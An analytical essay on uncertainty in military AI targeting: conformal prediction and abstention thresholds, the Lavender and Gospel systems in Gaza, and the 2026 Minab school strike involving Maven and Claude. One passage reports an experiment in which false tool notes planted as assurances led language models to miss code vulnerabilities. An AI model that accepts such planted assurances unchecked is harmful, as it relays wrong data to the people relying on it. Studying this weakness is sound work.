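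Engineers take 99 labelled images that the network did not train on. For each, they record the probability the network gave to the correct label. They sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th, which here is 20%. For a new image, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 20%. If the network gives launcher 94%, lorry 5% and bus 1%, the set is just "launcher". If it gives launcher 55%, lorry 40% and bus 5%, the set is "launcher or lorry".

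Over many such images, the set will contain the right label at least 90% of the time, even if the network is poor, though a worse network produces larger sets. This guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same mix of conditions as the 99 images.

A system can abstain when its prediction set contains two labels. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) applies this to face photographs for official documents. The system accepts a photograph if the set contains only "compliant", rejects it if the set contains only "violation", and asks for a new photograph if the set contains both labels or neither. A targeting system could similarly ask for another sensor pass.

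The guarantee is weaker for rare targets because it holds only on average. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it doesn't extend to every subgroup. If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, the sets could leave out "launcher" for all 100 and still be right for 99% of vehicles. They could also include "launcher" for every launcher but wrongly label hundreds of civilian lorries. Engineers can calibrate each class separately, but then they need enough labelled examples of launchers in the relevant conditions.

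Distribution shift breaks the guarantee. As the previous section showed, a worse image can still get 94% for launcher, and the set would then contain only "launcher", with no warning. According to *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), the sets contain the right label less often than promised when hard cases become more common. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that a change in how common each class is can have the same effect, even if the images look the same. That paper suggests collecting new calibration data for each setting, but this, like retraining, is too slow for a sudden change in the weather.

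*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) shows how large the failure can be. Lee calibrated models on supply-chain records from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, aiming for 90% of their prediction sets to contain the right answer, and tested them on later records. Across eight tasks, that share fell by between 0.1 and 77 percentage points. Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks but did not distinguish the harmless changes from the severe ones. Supply-chain records are very different from sensor images, but in the radar experiment, too, detecting a change did not reveal how much accuracy had fallen.

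*Beyond Confidence* adds a separate threshold for abstaining and tests it on photographs and lidar scans with simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur. As conditions worsened, the system's abstention rate rose from 13.5% to 63.4%. Coverage stayed above the 90% target for photographs, but for lidar Kumar, Darabi and colleagues report only that it stayed above 84.5%, which is short of the target. A designer would want the system to abstain more in bad weather, but withholding nearly two-thirds of its answers leaves most of the work to people.

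### How often to abstain

An abstention threshold should depend on how serious each kind of mistake is. *Beyond Confidence* sets the threshold to maximise the share of bad predictions withheld minus the share of good ones withheld. This gives the two rates equal weight, which rarely suits a decision about an attack.

A simple alternative is to recommend an attack only if

P(target) > F ÷ (F + M)

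where F is the cost of attacking something that is not a target and M is the cost of letting a real target go. If commanders judge a wrongful attack 19 times as bad as a missed launcher, the probability must exceed 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. In the invented launcher example, even two independent sensors that agreed in haze reached only 66%, so the software should ask for more evidence.

In air defence, failing to shoot can be the worse error. If a captain judges letting a missile through to be ten times as bad as shooting at a friendly aircraft, the captain should fire when the chance that a contact is a missile exceeds 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. In the *Gettysburg* example, a silent contact had a 71% chance of being a missile if the IFF equipment worked and a 5% chance if it had failed, so even this captain should hold fire if the equipment had failed.

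The rule is crude, because commanders can't easily put numbers on lives and the law sets limits that no trade-off can override. It also needs a probability that is accurate for current conditions, and the system can't produce one from bad data. When nobody can estimate that probability, the system should withhold its recommendation and give the reason.

When the system abstains too often, targets escape and staff must examine the withheld cases by hand, probably in bad weather, when they are least able to. If the system shows nothing when it abstains, an operator may assume that nothing is there. Operators who see constant warnings may also start to ignore them or switch the check off. A threshold that withholds 336 correct answers to stop 96 wrong ones may be sensible for approving a strike but much too strict for deciding where to point a camera.

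### What should travel with a fused result

A check helps only if its result reaches the person or program that makes the next decision. Systems often send each other finished tracks because these take much less bandwidth than raw data. Gammelli and colleagues point out that this leaves the receiver least able to correct earlier errors. They recommend sending at least the uncertainty and the time of measurement with each track.

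**Source.** The message should name the original sensor or record as well as the system that forwarded it. Otherwise, a receiver can't tell two independent reports from one report that arrived by two routes.

The time a sensor takes a reading matters more than the time the reading arrives. A lorry moving at 15 m per second travels 900 m in a minute, so software that treats a minute-old position as current could place the lorry beside the wrong building. Records about buildings need a date even more, because no stream of new readings will contradict an old entry.

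**Sensor condition.** A missing IFF reply should come with the state of the IFF equipment, which the new watch on *Gettysburg* did not know.

The standard fusion formula hides disagreement between sensors. Suppose two independent sensors, each with a 9 m error, report positions for the same lorry that are 100 m apart. The formula puts the lorry midway between them and gives an error of 6.4 m, the same as if the sensors had agreed, because it calculates the error only from how accurate the sensors are supposed to be. Unless the message also includes the 100 m gap, the receiver gets a position that looks precise but is probably wrong.

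How to show all this to an operator without overwhelming them is a separate problem of display design.

### Language models that summarise the data

Operators may increasingly receive these warnings through language models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that Maven Smart System reportedly includes Claude, Anthropic's language model. A model that condenses several reports into a paragraph could leave out a sensor warning or repeat, without checking, a statement that the data is sound.

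An experiment in software security gives some idea of the second risk. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked eleven language model configurations to judge whether code was vulnerable. They also gave the models notes in the style of an automatic code-analysis tool, some of them deliberately false. A false assurance described a safety check that did not exist, and a false alarm described an existing check as missing.

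False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never lowered accuracy significantly. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed a false alarm in 80% of its answers but a false assurance in only 28%. It often did not look for the error unprompted, but when asked to check each note directly, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

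The experiment did not involve sensors or weapons, so it is an analogy, not evidence about Maven. But "sensor healthy" and "two sources agree" are the same kind of assurance. A model that accepts them without checking would relay data from the drifting sensor and the duplicated feed without a warning.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. The best-performing instruction gained 18 points in the first test but only 8 on new code, which was not statistically significant. Having the model check every note in a separate step before judging the code worked better. On new code, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

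The models in this experiment could read the full code. A model that receives only a fused track and a "healthy" label cannot check the label, so a separate checking step would need the original readings, their times and the sensor's recent test scores. That step should also report what it finds. In a development test, Liu and Gao gained 13 points by showing the model which notes the code contradicted, but only 6 by removing those notes without telling it.

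## Lavender and the Gospel: recommendations built on incomplete records in Gaza

A tracking filter can check a lorry's position against a second sensor, but no sensor measures whether a man belongs to an armed group. Software has to infer membership from records that show, for example, whom he calls, where he sleeps and which phone he carries. In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, Israeli intelligence used two systems that draw on such records. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other physical objects as targets, and Lavender links people to armed groups.

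Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call that relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war. The Israeli military disputes much of it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

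### What the two systems do

Israel's military, the IDF (2024), writes that the Gospel combines large datasets and suggests which objects an analyst should investigate. It says the analyst must then examine the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. Reserve officers told Ori Schwarz (2026) that the system ranks its suggestions by probability and importance. One building might get a probability of 80% and another 30%. Users can lower the minimum probability at which they investigate a suggestion.

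The main gain from these systems is speed. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) cites a reported increase "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day". Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). It is unknown how many of those targets the Gospel first suggested.

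The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US think-tank, found that an early version of the system had training data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because analysts had thrown away the cases they rejected. Software trained that way can learn what weapons stores have in common, but not which of those features they share with ordinary warehouses. One of the institute's vice presidents hoped the military had since fixed this.

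According to Abraham's sources, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Its list of characteristics is secret, but a book by the then commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often.

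In a statement published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. A 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science centre seems to contradict that denial. Abraham obtained the slides, which show a machine that learns the features of known Hamas operatives and rates other Palestinians by their similarity to them. The speaker said the military had used it in 2021. The quoted parts of the lecture don't name Lavender, so they don't prove that Lavender worked this way, but they show that the military had a system of the kind it denies using.

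### How a phone changes a score

These systems often attribute all of a phone's data to one person. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged people whose phone had once belonged to a Hamas operative. If the software has no record that the phone changed owners, it attributes the old owner's contacts and movements to the new one. When two brothers share a phone, the calls of both may count towards one brother's score.

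A lost phone creates a different problem because it produces no new data. The software could keep the man's old score, lower its confidence or treat the missing data as suspicious, and the published accounts don't say which Lavender did. Many residents had no phone of their own even before the war. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a prewar count of 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions, in a territory of about 2.3 million people.

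War also changes what a record means. In an invented example, 40% of militants and 2% of other men change phones every few months in peacetime. A phone change then multiplies the odds that a man is a militant by 0.40 ÷ 0.02, or 20. If the rest of his record suggests a 10% chance, the odds are 1 to 9, and the phone change raises them to 20 to 9, a 69% chance.

Then bombing starts and families flee. Now 60% of militants and 50% of other men change phones, so the multiplier should be only 1.2 and the chance should be about 12%. Software that still uses the peacetime multiplier will show 69%. This is distribution shift again, in records instead of images. The IDF says it regularly updates Lavender and verifies its data, but correct data about a man's new phone would not help if the software gave it the wrong weight.

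Phone data could also cause errors after Lavender had scored someone. Abraham describes tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", that alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. If the marked man had given his phone to his brother, the alert could lead officers to the brother's house even though Lavender had scored the marked man correctly. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said this "happened often" and accounted for most of the mistakes.

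### What a 10% error rate would mean

Four of Abraham's sources said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found about 90% of them correctly linked to Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the list. If the same rate applied to every name:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people wrongly marked

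This is an estimate of wrong names, not deaths. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number changed all the time. No public record shows how many of those people Israel attacked.

The figure also assumes that the 90% applies to the names Lavender marked, not to everyone it scored. That is the only sensible reading, because wrongly flagging 10% of all civilians in Gaza would have produced more than 200,000 names. Wrongly flagging only about one resident in 600 would produce 3,700, so, as with the missile launchers, a tiny false-alarm rate is enough to cause many errors.

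If the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 13% because of chance, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. A larger problem is that the threshold moved after the check. B. said officers were under constant pressure to find targets and attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran short. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 names that was 90% correct, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 names that were only 70% correct. The full list would contain 2,000 + 5,100 = 7,100 errors, or 19% rather than the quoted 10%.

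### Who checked the sample, and what counted as a member

An error rate measured by people depends on what information they had. If the staff read the same intercepted calls that Lavender had used, they would probably repeat its mistakes about who owned a phone, and the check would miss those mistakes. Captured membership records that Lavender had never used would make a better test. Abraham doesn't report what evidence the staff used, or whether they saw each person's score before deciding.

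The definition of a member matters at least as much. Abraham writes that the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere describes the misidentified 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. These tests differ because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed police and civil defence workers. The IDF's rules allow attacks on members of an organised armed group, such as the military wing, or on people taking a direct part in hostilities, but not on people merely because they work for a Hamas ministry.

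Suppose 270 people in a sample of 300 have some link to Hamas, but 60 of them are police officers, rescue workers or former members. The system is 90% accurate if any link counts as correct, and 70% accurate if those 60 count as errors. Across 37,000 names, the same system would make 3,700 errors by the first definition and 11,100 by the second.

There is some evidence that Lavender was trained on a loose definition of a militant. One source, who worked with the team that trained it, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. A system trained on those examples will flag more people like them, and a reviewer who uses the same loose definition will mark the results correct. B. said that the military at times defined an operative more broadly, and the system then flagged civil defence personnel and police.

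Even a complete file on a man may not settle whether he is a militant. The Spokesman-Review describes a man in Lebanon whom Israel targeted in a later campaign. His family called him a former Hezbollah fighter who had moved into administration, while Israel said he worked on "military and financial matters" for the group. Both descriptions may be true, and phone records cannot determine whether he should count as a militant, because that is a question of law and policy.

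### The dispute over 20-second reviews

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was a man, and did dozens a day. "I had zero added value as a human," he said. The check relied on the assumption that a marked woman must be a mistake, since the armed wings have no women. Listening to the voice on the phone would reveal that a man had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother, an error B. called common.

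Approving a strike also required an assessment of harm to bystanders, which the 20 seconds did not include. The figure comes from one officer's account of his own work, although other sources agreed that the only required check on a junior target's identity was to confirm his sex.

| Claim in Abraham's investigation | Who made it | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four sources | No such kill list exists |
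| Staff needed to check only that a target was male | Several sources; B. gave the 20 seconds | An analyst must examine each target independently |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths were acceptable per junior militant | Two sources | Commanders assess each strike individually |
| Officers lowered the score threshold when targets ran short | B. | Inclusion in Lavender alone cannot make someone a target |

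Both accounts could be partly right, because the IDF mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what they did. A rule requiring an independent examination doesn't show that one took place, and an unnamed officer's description of one unit may not apply to others. Schwarz notes reports of officers catching errors, including a case where software had misidentified a list of pupils sitting an exam as a list of possible militants. That mistake could have put about 1,000 teenagers under suspicion.

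The officers had different motives for speaking. Abraham says in GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* that his sources include whistleblowers and people who speak openly because they think everything Israel did in the war was justified. B. defended Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, so he had little reason to invent a story that made his own reviews look worthless. Senior officers also debated whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised by The Jerusalem Post.

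A longer review was possible in principle. Spending twenty seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have spent an hour on each name in 37 days. The military may not have had a hundred analysts to spare, but the time per name depended on how many targets commanders wanted and how soon. Amoroso and colleagues call this shortage of time induced scarcity, because nothing about the targets themselves required such speed. They quote a source who said staff were judged on how many targets they generated.

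### Thresholds and permitted civilian deaths

Later accounts focus more on the level of certainty commanders accepted than on how quickly analysts approved targets. *Data-driven deaths* (The National, 2025) reports that target officers were apparently content with an 80% probability that a target was a militant. If F is the harm of killing the wrong person and M is the harm of sparing a militant, a strike is justified only when this probability exceeds F ÷ (F + M). An 80% threshold therefore treats killing the wrong person as four times as bad as sparing a militant, and a 90% threshold treats it as nine times as bad. Neither ratio includes harm to the people living with the target.

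According to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, officials lowered the criteria for killing someone at home and raised the number of civilians they were willing to kill in each strike. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* also argues that the software was not the only cause of the civilian toll, and points to Israel's long-standing approach to targeting.

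Limiting the number of bystanders killed per strike can save more people than identifying targets more accurately. Suppose 1,000 strikes on homes each kill the target and ten civilians, and 10% of the targets are misidentified. The strikes kill 10,000 bystanders and 100 wrongly chosen targets. Perfect identification would prevent 100 strikes and save 1,100 of those 10,100 people, or about 11%. A rule that halved the number of bystanders killed per strike would save 5,000, even if Lavender became no more accurate. Schwarz argues more generally that the system could have legitimised mass killing even if it made no errors.

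The software still mattered. In earlier wars, intelligence staff built the case against a few dozen senior commanders by hand. They could not have done that for tens of thousands of junior members in a few weeks, so the decision to attack junior members at home depended on automated scoring. The IDF told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools "minimised collateral damage". It could support that claim by publishing error rates and casualty estimates for strikes with and without the tools.

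Amoroso and colleagues argue that using a system with a known 10% error rate breaches the law of war because it makes some attacks virtually certain to hit people the law protects. That conclusion seems hasty, since human analysts also make mistakes, and any army that carries out thousands of strikes can be virtually certain that some will be wrong. Their argument is stronger where a longer check was feasible and commanders told staff to skip it.

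### Three explanations for a bad approval

A strike may kill a civilian whom an officer had approved as a militant because the score was poor, the officer trusted it too much, a commander set a threshold that let weak cases through, or all three.

To test the score, investigators would need the dated inputs the system had that day and independent evidence of who the person was. They could then find out whether a reassigned phone had raised his score. They would also need to check other people with similar scores, because a well-calibrated score of 90% is still wrong about one time in ten. If only six in ten of those people turned out to be militants, the scores were too high.

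An officer can over-trust a system's recommendations only if they are free to reject them. Investigators could use logs to check whether contrary evidence was available, whether the officer opened it, and how often that officer rejected a name. A near-zero rejection rate would suggest over-trust, but an order to approve names would produce the same rate. A better test would be to add known civilians to the queue and give officers the time and authority to reject them. Researchers have studied how Israeli military personnel respond to algorithmic advice, but an experiment can't establish what happened in a particular approval.

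A permissive threshold would show up in orders, so investigators would look there for the minimum score in force each day, the definition of a militant, the permitted number of civilian deaths and who changed them. If bad approvals jumped on days when the minimum fell, while accuracy at each score stayed the same, the threshold would be the most likely cause. An officer who approved a case scored at 80% when that was the minimum may have fully understood the risk.

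Abraham's account fits the last explanation best for junior targets. His sources said they were essentially told to treat Lavender's output as an order, which left little room for personal bias. But commanders may have over-trusted the system by applying the 90% accuracy found in one sample to a list whose threshold and definition kept changing. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that it is difficult to identify a system's precise role in a particular attack without privileged access. The military holds the scores, logs and orders that would settle that question for Gaza.

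## The strike on a school in Minab in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed much of Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the Iranian town of Minab while staff were sending the children home. The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader, and its building had once belonged to that base. Unlike Lavender's disputed records, which described people, the faulty record in this case described a building, and a recent satellite photograph would have shown the error.

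The Pentagon has published no findings, so most of the explanation comes from unnamed officials. In March, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported in The New York Times that a preliminary military inquiry held the United States responsible (*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*). They reported that officers at US Central Command, which runs the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. CNN's sources gave the same account to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*).

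Video shows what is very likely a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base, and only the United States uses Tomahawks in this war. Amnesty International could not confirm that the same type of missile hit the school (*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026). Officers had probably aimed the missiles at the school building. A stray missile is unlikely because the school was about 74 metres from the nearest target on the base. The building was also on a US target list, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*.

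### The death toll

Published casualty totals range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026) made the most careful count, matching names against independent sources. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* gives the Iranian Red Crescent's higher figure.

| Who counted | Deaths | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, March | 182 | 168 | Cohen and colleagues |
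| Iranian Red Crescent, March | 175 | Not given | Reuters |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156 | 120 | Airwars |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | At least 123 | Airwars |

Iranian state media probably mistook the total death toll for the number of children when it reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, since other Iranian statements gave 168 as the total. The prosecutor later lowered that total to 156, including a fetus. The building housed both a boys' school and a girls' school, though many press reports describe it as a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead.

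### A school for about ten years

Satellite images from October 2013 show the building inside the base's outer wall, with guard posts nearby. By October 2016, new walls separated it from the base, the guard posts were gone, and it had three gates of its own. Reuters dates the dividing wall to mid-2015. Images from 2017 and 2018 show a play area and painted walls, and one from December 2025 shows people in the yard. Amnesty International could not establish exactly when the school opened.

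The school could be found without satellite imagery. Its website had photographs of pupils in class, and a local business directory showed its alley with a sign reading "Girls School".

The base also contained a clinic, which Iran walled off more recently and opened to the public in 2025. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the strike also hit the clinic. No public account describes how US records listed the clinic. If they also listed it as a military building, more than one entry had been overlooked.

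### The target record and the 2019 note

The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each target has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its record up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the school's record. The exact wording of that record is unclear. Barnes and colleagues report that it labelled the school as a military target, while one of the Post's sources said someone had identified the building as a factory.

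A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that a US analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the discovery did not spread far enough among intelligence and military staffs. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, explains that the analyst recorded the changes in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the database entry.

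That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. When the war made the navy a top target, Central Command needed records that few people had been maintaining.

The United States had made a similar mistake in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and taken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

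### What staff should have checked

Old data is normal in targeting, so officers are supposed to update old Defense Intelligence Agency records with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the first images and intelligence a targeting officer receives are only the start of the work.

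Legal advisers then review each target, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a lawyer who received only the old label would not have found the error. The lawyer can judge whether a naval facility is a lawful target, but needs someone else to establish that the site is still a naval facility.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes another check, in which people review the targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a computer comparison of old and new images of the site. The comparison is good at finding changes that people overlook, so running it only after a person notices something odd is an obvious weakness.

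A separate, optional process called target vetting tests the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but nobody has publicly established whether Central Command carried it out.

The Pentagon also keeps a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Bryant told the Associated Press that the list was known to be out of date when he worked there. According to NPR, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then made a 90% cut to the civilian-protection teams that helped maintain it, leaving Central Command with one person on that work. A former Pentagon official blamed the strike on such cuts. The cuts removed people who might have caught the error, but they don't explain why it had already gone uncorrected for years.

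Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that the law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Just Security argues that failing to make reasonable checks breaches this duty even if everyone involved sincerely believed the record, although a war crime would generally require intent. Iran had duties too, and Amnesty International says it should not have put a school beside a military base.

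### What the Maven Smart System does

The US data company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think-tank CSIS, describes a program that puts many sources of data on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

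On that map, image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone pictures. When a user selects one, the system lists the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, compares their distance, fuel and time to strike, and can rank them. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Language models let users ask questions in ordinary English, summarise documents and look for patterns among thousands of detections.

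Before the war, Maven suggested targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post. Barnes and colleagues describe a narrower role for Claude, the language model in the system. It worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not create targets directly.

These functions help a commander decide which target matters most and what can reach it, but they don't require anyone to find out what a building is currently used for.

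### How an old record gets through

A database entry could have a number, accurate coordinates for a building that still exists, and the wrong label, "naval facility". Software could copy the entry, place it correctly on the map, rank the building highly because Iran's navy is a priority, and find a ship with a missile in range. None of these steps would test whether the label is correct.

An invented example shows how the risk of a wrong label grows as a list ages. Suppose that 1% of the military buildings on a list pass into civilian use each year. The share that has changed after ten years is:

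1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096

A list of 1,000 such buildings would then contain about 96 civilian ones. If an analyst was rightly 95% sure of a label when it was new, that confidence should since have fallen to 86% (0.95 × 0.904). If the software still displays 95%, the figure is now too high.

No public evidence shows that the school's record went through Maven in this way. Just Security suggests that Maven or a similar tool may have given the old label "a false aura of analytical confidence". That is plausible, and the effect would matter most if the screen showed the label without its source or age. But officers could also have trusted the old label if they had read it in a spreadsheet.

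### The effect of speed

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. That pace averages one target every 86 seconds, too little time to begin and complete a proper review of each target when its turn came.

The school was a fixed building, and Albergotti's sources say the site would have been on a list that planners prepared in advance. If so, it could have been checked before the war began. A basic check would involve finding a recent image, comparing it with the record and searching for the address online. If this took half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. That is a lot of work, but feasible for a military that chose the day the war would begin.

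The full target list was much longer than one day's targets, and planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the volume could have overwhelmed the Defense Intelligence Agency analysts at Central Command. Three others said that older targets might not have been vetted again.

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. This could be true if analysts spend the time they save on checking. But if commanders use it to attack more targets, each record gets no more attention than before, and the same error rate produces more bad strikes. By early April, US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to a White House count cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

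### Was AI to blame?

Many people immediately suspected that AI was involved, because the Pentagon had been advertising its use. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked about its role. Officials told Barnes and colleagues that investigators had examined AI models and other software, and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. They attributed it to human error.

Albergotti, writing for the news site Semafor, reports that his sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who compile target lists and study satellite photographs. He adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information. He also says that even an internet search could have prevented the error.

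The first half of this argument is fairly strong. The building had probably been on a target list for years, and the 2019 note was lost in a gap between databases that had nothing to do with machine learning. The second half describes a tool that the United States could have used, and a program that searched public listings for every target would quite likely have found the school. Central Command had Maven and Claude, but no account suggests that anyone had set them to do this. The result might also have been ambiguous, because a language model asked whether the site had military links could correctly have answered yes. The school belonged to a network with ties to the IRGC, and its published address was "behind Asef Brigade", a missile unit.

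In July, CNN's reporting shifted some of the blame from analysts to commanders. According to sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises an earlier CNN report, adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets.

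If that account is right, "human error" is too mild a description, because somebody decided to accept the risk. The warnings apparently concerned the age of the data in general, so they don't show that any commander knew the building was a school.

The commanders do not seem to have shown much automation bias either, since they overrode a correct warning from the software. Officers further down may still have trusted the target list too much, perhaps because it appeared in a polished system or because they assumed another agency had checked it. They could just as easily have made that assumption about a paper list, as happened in Belgrade.

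The claim that the military relied too much on AI has weaker support. O'Connor writes that media reports, citing US officials, attributed the strike partly to this over-reliance, but he does not name the reports. Klare says that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was placed on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The New York Times and CNN do not mention such a list in their accounts of the preliminary findings, and Klare calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

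On present evidence, the main causes were an outdated record, a correction that never reached it and a decision to strike despite warnings. AI probably contributed indirectly, by making it possible to attack so many targets so quickly. Investigators could check Maven's logs for evidence of a more direct role. The logs should show whether the system suggested or ranked the school, what label and date it displayed, and who cleared the warning. It would be especially useful to know whether staff dismissed warnings one at a time or cleared thousands together.

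### What the Pentagon has published

At a briefing on 4 March, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, showed a map of US and Israeli strikes that included Minab. Hegseth said that the Pentagon was investigating, but it has released neither a report nor a summary. By June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, according to Airwars.

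Within a week of the strike, staff had completed two stages of the usual damage assessment, which indicated that US forces had hit the school. In the third stage, analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this review by early July. A US official said an independent investigation had replaced it, while other sources saw no reason not to do both.

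A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted findings in April, which Central Command then held. The US official said that the failures went back years and needed further study. During the delay, only a handful of people were allowed to see the interviews, so officers still planning strikes could not learn from them. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

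Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That may explain why officers wanted to hit the base, but not why they had the school, a separate building, on the target list ten years after a wall went up around it.

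President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. In June he said, "I don't think it was us," and in July he doubted that any report could be conclusive. Senators tried to block Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon released its report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked in a letter of 24 July why the school had stayed on the target list after an analyst's warning. The Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November, according to O'Connor. By contrast, it accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

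### Would other safeguards have saved the school?

In the Minab case, the platform reportedly warned officers that the data was old, so just adding a date to the record would probably have changed nothing. Software that blocked any target with old evidence until someone attached a recent image might have worked.

It also matters which date the system shows. Kaine writes that staff kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. If each review had reset the date, an officer in 2026 would have seen a recent approval based on an old picture. The useful date is the day a sensor or a person last observed how the building was being used.

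An automatic comparison of images could have caught the missed conversion, but only if the earlier image predated it. Between 2013 and 2025, the building gained walls, gates and a painted playground. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery in use was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the walls and murals were already there. A program that compared a 2019 image with one from 2026 would have found little more than fresh paint, so it would have needed to recognise the building as a school rather than only detect changes.

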